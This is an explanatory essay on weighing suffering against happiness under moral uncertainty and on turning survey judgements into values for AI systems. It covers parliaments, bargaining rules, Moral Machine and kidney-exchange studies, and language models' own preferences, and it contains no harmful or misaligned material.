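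The method also depends on where zero is. If all three programmes include the same street party, which adds 20 units of happiness to each, the differences between them don't change, but X now wins with 38.5 points to Z's 35.2. The formula also doesn't allow negative values, so it can't rank a programme that does more harm than good until somebody moves the zero. Leicht expects most theories that measure value to have a zero of their own, but somebody still has to decide whether to count the street party.

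For research on suffering, the most worrying problem with equal sums is that they give little influence to a view that mainly counts against one terrible option. Suppose one of four programmes involves torture. A view on which only avoiding torture matters gives the other three programmes 33.3 points each, while a view on which only the benefits of the torture programme matter gives that programme all 100. The torture programme is then rejected only if credence in the first view is above 75%. With variance normalisation, just over 50% would be enough. Leicht defends this kind of result by arguing that a theory with one clear favourite should have more influence when the decision-maker is choosing a single option. That is reasonable for choosing a favourite, but it makes a disaster too hard to rule out.

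### Using only the rankings

Borda scoring needs no units because it uses only each theory's ranking. *Moral Uncertainty* defines an option's score on a theory as the number of options below it minus the number above it. The symmetric view ranks the programmes Y, Z, X, and the other two views rank them X, Z, Y. Since the two rankings are opposites and each has half the credence, all three programmes score 0 overall.

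The method can't break the tie because it ignores how close Z comes to being best on each view. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for theories that rank options without measuring the distances between them. Near-copies of an option can also change the result, as they did when Borda counts combined people's choices. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five scores highest, but doing nothing wins if the train can be diverted by flipping the switch either left or right. Giving each way of flipping the switch half weight avoids this.

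### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that moral theories send delegates to a parliament. He called the idea "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it left many details open. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the parliament in the example has 50 symmetric delegates, 30 negative-leaning ones and 20 who care only about suffering.

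Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain and then vote while believing that a lottery will decide the outcome. An option with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of winning, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an unpopular option can't win by luck.

Without a deal, Y and X would get 50 votes each and have equal chances in the lottery. The symmetric delegates value Y at 30 and X at 10, so they would expect 20 from the lottery, but they value Z at 21. The negative-leaning delegates would expect 6.5 from the lottery and get 7.5 from Z. The suffering-only delegates would expect 5 and get 6. All the delegates should therefore agree on Z, without anyone comparing units between theories.

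Newberry and Ord argue that parliaments are better than maximising expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose Z prevented only 4 units of suffering instead of 6. Whatever the common unit, X or Y would then have a higher expected choiceworthiness than Z. Newberry and Ord think some parliaments could still choose such a compromise. With the lottery, however, the symmetric delegates would get 19 from Z instead of an expected 20, and the other delegates would also do worse under Z. The delegates would agree to Z only if they disliked taking risks.

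A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equally likely theories rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the decisions come up one at a time, the parliament may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have made. Putting all the decisions to the delegates at once would solve this, because they could give way on matters they cared less about, but it would make the decision too complicated to be practical.

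The result also depends on the bargaining rules. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, study the parliament using the mathematics of bargaining. A standard rule in that field is the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them. If the alternative is to do nothing, and each view's gain has its credence as an exponent, the product for Z is

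21^0.5 × 7.5^0.3 × 6^0.2 ≈ 12.0

The product is 10 for X and 0 for Y, so Z wins. If we set happiness instead of suffering to 1 on the negative-leaning view, every product would roughly double and the order would stay the same. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but the choice of starting point does. Y scores 0 because it produces no gain on the suffering-only view. It would still score 0 if it added a billion units of happiness, or if we gave that view a credence of only 0.001.

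Rethink Priorities has an online Moral Parliament Tool, in which users assign delegates to different worldviews and compare the budget allocations that various voting and bargaining rules produce. This helps users check whether a recommendation depends on one rule.

### When a lexical view takes over

A tiny credence in an extreme view can determine the expected choiceworthiness of every option. Suppose the board member has 99% credence in the symmetric view and 1% in a view with a rate of 10,000. If a unit of happiness counts 1 on both views, a unit of suffering counts 0.99 + 100 on average, so the combined rate is about 101. If instead a unit of suffering counts 1 on both views, the combined rate is about 1.01.

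A lexical view is the extreme case of this. If happiness counts 1, suffering that no happiness can outweigh counts as infinitely bad, so a project that causes such suffering has an expected value of minus infinity for anyone whose credence in the view is above zero. The board member should presumably also have some credence in a view on which preventing the project would be infinitely bad. The total then includes both plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this would prevent their method from ever recommending anything.

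Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts causes the same problem. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, has an infinite reason to go to church. They expect a solution to that problem to work for moral theories too, but think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. The usual proposal is to limit how good or bad anything can be, which they think has severe side effects.

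They also offer two replies specific to moral theories. One is to treat a lexical view as a ranking without distances and use Borda scoring, so that the view can't contribute an infinite difference. The other is to be uncertain about the common unit as well. Suppose a project causes a week of torture and enough happiness to make up for 100 such weeks on the symmetric view. On a threshold view, the torture belongs to a higher tier and the happiness only breaks ties. If happiness has the same value on both views, everything on the symmetric view belongs to the lower tier, and the threshold view determines the verdict. If torture is equally bad on both views instead, the project's net benefit of 99 weeks on the symmetric view belongs to the higher tier too.

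The board member may not know which of these matches is right. If she has 1% credence in the threshold view, a credence of about 0.01% in the symmetric view matched on torture is enough to favour approving the project. The lexical view then no longer determines the decision automatically, but the decision depends on a very small credence in one way of matching the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues, who use an example about lying to save lives, admit that matching on the lesser good seems more natural.

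Equal sums and parliaments limit a lexical view more directly. Under equal sums, the view can't assign more than 100 points, and in a parliament, a credence of 1% gets it only one delegate in a hundred. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that limiting the view this way has a drawback. The philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that any method for uncertain choices must let tiny chances of huge stakes dominate the decision, be too timid about pursuing large gains, or produce circular choices like the parliament's.

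The view that suffering and happiness can't be compared causes a related problem. It doesn't rank X and Y, so we could fill the gap with any exchange rate, including one large enough to outweigh every other view. MacAskill and colleagues suggest equalising the variance across views for each way of filling the gap. A view with 0.01% credence then has too little influence to overturn a clear verdict from the other views.

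### What people consider a good compromise

All these methods rely on philosophers' intuitions about what a sensible compromise looks like. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested ordinary people's intuitions by comparing the sum of gains with the Nash product. Participants were American adults on Mechanical Turk who had passed a chart-reading test, which 646 of 3,239 people did.

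Participants imagined that a health department was choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and they chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, less travel, cheaper visits or longer lives. For example, one proposal might save people in two of the groups $101 per visit and those in the third group $1, while another might save everyone $51. The uneven proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the even one has a much higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

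The survey had four versions, each taken by 102 people. One version had only text. The others added a chart in which the area represented the sum, a chart in which the volume represented the product, or both. Each version received 216 answers to questions on which the two rules disagreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Area | 76% | 12% |
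| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

The product beat the sum by a wide margin in every version, even when the chart highlighted the sum. But people may have found the numbers difficult without a chart. When both rules favoured the same proposal, it received only 42% of answers in the version without charts, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In the versions with charts, it received 64–76%.

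Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for inequality. When this rule and the product favoured different options, participants preferred the product's choice. But the two rules never disagreed when the penalty was moderate, so a moderate dislike of inequality could explain the answers equally well, and the results don't show that people actually multiply. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose the middle option. Every group gained something from every proposal, so the study doesn't show what people think when a compromise makes somebody suffer.

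It also concerns compromises between groups of people. A group that gets $1 while others get $101 can complain of unfairness, but as MacAskill and colleagues point out, nobody can be unfair to a theory. In a closer test, respondents would read about one person torn between the three views and say whether she should choose X, Y or Z.

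## Using the result to teach an AI system values

Suppose the fund's board has settled on a rate of 3 and wants an AI system to sort the small grant applications that nobody has time to read. The system would take its goals from people's judgements or behaviour, which researchers call value learning.

### From answers to actions

With pairwise comparisons, value learning has four steps. People choose between cases, a model fits scores to their choices, programmers turn the scores into a rule, and the system applies the rule to cases that no respondent ever saw. The board's rule could be

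value = happiness − 3 × suffering

Someone then applies for a grant for a fireworks display. The system estimates 900 units of happiness for the crowd and 250 units of suffering for frightened dogs. The value is 900 − 3 × 250 = 150, so it recommends the grant. The respondents compared headaches with concerts and never considered fireworks, so using the rule here assumes that the same rate applies.

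The board can at least read this rule and argue with it. In a chatbot trained with a reward model, the rate may not exist as a number anywhere. If the people who compare responses tend to prefer advice that avoids pain, the chatbot may learn a high rate without anyone having chosen it.

### The Moral Machine votes

Moral Machine is a website that shows people a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks whom it should kill. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make such decisions itself.

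"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" describes each possible outcome of a self-driving car's dilemma with 23 features, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It fits a Thurstone model to each person's choices, giving every feature a fixed weight, and then averages the weights across people. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights. It is meant only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

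The system chose the same outcome as a vote among the fitted models of individual people in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the weights therefore changed little, but the test did not measure how well the system predicts real people's choices, because the voters were also models. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit may be too few. In their simulations with ten features, the method picked the right winner 84% of the time with 30 answers per person and 92% of the time with 100.

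They also prove that most common voting rules pick the same winner once the weights have been averaged. But the averaged model describes the whole population as one person who sometimes wavers, even when people are split into two camps with opposite views. The result therefore doesn't resolve the board's disagreement about medians and averages, because averaging the weights has already hidden it.

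Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because a Thurstone model assigns them larger weights. If someone always chose the option with less suffering, her weight for suffering would grow without limit, as score gaps do when answers are unanimous, so her influence would depend on the cap the programmers set.

Later projects dealt with the shortage of answers in two ways. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats each person's weights as a variation on those of a group, so that other people's answers help to estimate them. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, this improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. Some of them also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on a system for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part, many of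 them answering up to 100 comparisons. The models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A fund would probably learn more from a small, well-informed group like this than from a million visitors to a website.

### The kidney exchange weights

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is not a match. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's moral judgements to break the ties.

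They first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should take into account. This excluded attributes such as race, which most people thought a policy should not consider. Another 289 people then compared eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. A Bradley–Terry model gave the most popular type, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, a worth of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission had a worth of 0.236.

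In simulations, the new algorithm matched about 62% of patients, the same share as the old one. But it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Nearly all of this difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these numbers as weights, because a ratio of votes doesn't show how many times more valuable one option is than another. Freedman and colleagues made the same point, and tested how much the sizes of the weights mattered by replacing them with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). The algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each type.

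In principle, the sizes of the weights can matter even for a tie. Suppose the algorithm can match either one patient of the most popular type and one of the least popular, or two patients of the second most popular type. The first pair has the higher total under the original weights (1.003 against 0.472), but the second pair has the higher total under the nearly equal weights (1.998 against 1.993). Such cases seem to have had little effect in the simulations. In trades between suffering and happiness, however, the size of the weight decides the outcome.

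Freedman and colleagues never let the weights reduce the number of transplants. Their survey had not asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another, so they thought it would be wrong to use the answers for such decisions. They also did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and doctors. A later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), uses a model that allows for differences between people's preferences.

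### What people say when asked for their reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Many reasoned in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent.

Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. Several had heard that patients on dialysis live for 5–10 years on average, and counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. Two thought a patient's children mattered only if they were young. One did not distinguish between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations".

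A standard model would misrepresent this last person as adding up suffering, which she doesn't do. Suppose she gives 0 points to a patient without children and 1 point to a patient with one or two. The straight line that best fits these values rises by half a point per child, so it implies that ten children add 5 points, when she would say they add 1.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about which facts mattered. Six were unsure of their judgements. Many said that assigning weights to features was closest to what they had been doing, but could only say which weights were larger, not give exact numbers.

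The food charity's models predicted people's choices well, but a model that reasons differently from people may still fail on unfamiliar cases, where accurate prediction matters most. Keswani and colleagues also considered more flexible models. If–then rules can include thresholds, but covering every situation could take too many rules to manage. Neural networks can learn complicated patterns, but people then find it hard to check why the system made a decision. The interviews also have a weakness, since people asked to explain a choice may describe the policy they would recommend instead of how they actually chose.

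### When the public is wrong

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that projects like the voting system use survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. If researchers grade a self-driving car by how closely it follows the survey, a high grade means the car's choices match the respondents' judgements, which may be wrong.

Noothigattu and colleagues reply that ethicists have argued about the right principles for centuries, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. They also expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers to cancel out, but this happens only when the mistakes point in different directions. If nearly everyone underestimates how bad torture is because they have never experienced it, collecting more answers will not correct the error.

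Their more promising suggestion is to add ethical or legal principles over time and use people's votes only where the principles do not settle the matter. The board could forbid the system from recommending any project that causes severe pain without consent, and apply its rate of 3 to all other projects. The board would have to defend that principle with arguments, since the survey could measure only how many people agree with it.

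### Extreme cases and large plans

A fixed rate for trading suffering against happiness is the same for a headache as for torture, but people may not trade the two at the same rate. A system that learned a fixed rate only from questions about headaches would calculate that a finite amount of happiness could make up for a minute of burning, even for the respondents in Tomasik's survey who would not accept the burning for any amount of happiness.

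The best reply is to ask about extreme cases too, and to use a model that can represent a refusal. The system should also refer any case outside the range of the questions to a person. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues did not use their weights for decisions about numbers of patients.

Even a moderate error in the rate can be disastrous in a large plan. If a plan creates *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, its value at a rate of *w* is *H* − *wS*. The table compares a street party with a large plan that creates 3 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

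| | Happiness | Suffering | Value at a rate of 2 | Value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street party | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Large plan | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | +1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If the right rate is 4 but the system has learned 2, it will score the large plan a thousand times as high as the street party, even though the large plan is very harmful. Making the plan larger doesn't change whether it is good or bad, but it multiplies the harm the mistake causes. A system that searches many plans for the highest score will tend to choose plans like this one, because they score very high at a rate of 2.

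Survey results could easily be wrong by this much, since the averages in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues already differed by a factor of two. A small trial of a plan can show whether it causes more suffering than expected, but not which rate is right. So a system should not approve a large and irreversible plan whose value is positive at some plausible rates and negative at others.

### Changing views and exaggerated answers

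According to the forum proposal, people's ideal weights, the ones they believe are right, are likely to change as their behaviour catches up. A system that learned a rate of 2 this year would keep using it after most people had come to believe the right rate was 4. It might even slow the change, because if millions of people take its advice, a rate of 2 may start to seem normal to them. The next survey would then partly measure the system's influence.

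The system's developers could set an expiry date for the rate and repeat the survey when it expires, but they should not update the rate every week. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answers between sessions. A system that followed every such change would mostly be following noise. It would be better to update the rate after people have had time to discuss the question, and to publish the old and new rates together.

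Once respondents know that their answers will train an AI system, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 100 people say what share of a world's population must be happy for the world to be good. Sixty of them believe 50% is enough, and 40 believe it takes 90%. If everyone is honest, the average is 66%, a rate of about 1.9. If the 40 all answer 100% instead, the average rises to 70%, a rate of about 2.3. But if the 60 also exaggerate and answer about 17%, the average falls to 50%, and the 40 can't raise it again because they are already at the top of the scale.

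This undermines one reason for averaging, which is to protect minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* cites earlier work on using averages this way. The 40 do move the average when people answer honestly, but when both sides exaggerate enough, the 40 have no effect and the average equals the median.

One person among a million has little reason to misreport their views to sway the result, but an organised campaign might. Pairwise questions make this a little harder because respondents cannot type in an extreme number, but they can still choose the option with less suffering every time. Researchers could compare people recruited at random with volunteers who came through a campaign, and answers given before and after they announce the survey's purpose. Large differences would be a warning sign of manipulation, though some people may change their answers because they think harder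 when they learn that the stakes are high.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest combining the individual models into a few group models instead of a single average. The system could then report that the large plan is good according to people with rates below 3 and bad according to people with higher rates.

Somebody still has to decide how to use this information. If rates of 2 and 4 are equally likely, the average value of the large plan is zero in units of happiness. In units of suffering, the plan is worth +500,000 at a rate of 2 and −250,000 at a rate of 4, which averages +125,000. The difficulty of finding a common unit for moral theories therefore affects AI systems too.

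A more cautious system would approve plans that are good at almost every rate in the range, reject plans that are bad at almost every rate, and send the rest to people. Most participants in the kidney interviews would probably support this. Keswani and colleagues report that 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" so that people would not have to feel guilty. This wish to avoid guilt is a good reason to worry about oversight, because people who have it may approve whatever the computer recommends.

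Caution can also cause harm. If people must review every contested plan, some good projects will start late or not at all, and patients may be in pain while they wait for a decision.

Recording people's reasons would make such reviews more useful. A respondent who rejects the fireworks display may think frightened dogs matter more than the rule allows, doubt the estimate of 250 units, or object that nobody asked the neighbours. These reasons lead to different decisions about a silent laser show, a display in the desert and a display that the whole town has voted for.

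This is also a reason not to make preferences the target of value learning. A preference shows what someone picked, but people often want a system to respect the principle behind the choice, such as not hurting anyone without consent. They may also have no settled preference until they discuss the case, as with the four participants who changed their minds. A system could instead learn principles that people still accept after hearing objections. But principles are vaguer than numbers, and somebody has to decide how they apply to fireworks. Choices are still useful evidence alongside principles, because they can reveal that people do not follow a principle they profess.

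### Language models as judges

Putting the questions to a language model, much as Lei and colleagues did for UtilityBench, would be faster and cheaper than surveying people, but the answers would reflect the model's own weighting of suffering against happiness.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred such weights from models' choices between pairs of outcomes. For example, if a model chose to save 300 people from one country as often as 100 from another, it would be treating one life in the second country as worth three in the first. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which uses the same method, reports that such studies have found coherent preferences that developers did not intend, including valuing people of some nationalities above others.

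Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) studied pain and pleasure directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They had nine language models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, and in another, that choosing 2 would bring a moment of pleasure. The researchers varied the stated intensity of the feeling.

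Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted mild pain for the extra point but not severe pain, and it never gave up a point for pleasure. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded points against both. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain and tended to put points ahead of pleasure. A researcher who used one of these models as a survey respondent could therefore have found anything from a finite exchange rate to an apparently lexical view, depending on the model. Keeling and colleagues do not claim that any of the models felt anything. These models are now old, but newer ones may differ just as much, so a researcher would have to check.

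A model's choices may not reflect goals it pursues elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models in 2026. The researchers fitted scores to each model's choices between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. On average, the scores predicted that model's other choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

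Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written under the first condition, leaving out ties.

| Conditions compared | First entry preferred |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51% |
| An instruction to try hard, or no such instruction | 77% |
| A prompt that called the model "world-class", or one that called it "skilled" | 61% |
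| A harmful prize, or no stated prize | 41% |

The 51% is no better than chance, so the models did not write better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The other rows show that the test could detect changes in quality. The researchers conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model in other settings. They did not test the most advanced models, and a preference could affect a model's behavior without improving its writing. They cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

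Using language models as survey respondents is still a concern, because their choices are the data. A model's moral weights enter the result whether or not they would make it write a better essay. Advice about donations is also close to what the charitable fund wants from its system. If one model supplies the answers and another learns from them, the second may learn weights that no person endorsed.

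A thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people. The model's answers may agree closely because they come from the same training, so a small margin of error would not be evidence of what people think. Asking several models helps only if their developers trained them on different material.

Language models can still help to draft questions, translate them and look for contradictions in people's answers. Anyone who wants to use a model's answers in place of people's should first put the same questions to a large group of people, including questions about extreme suffering, and compare the model's exchange rates with theirs as well as its rankings.
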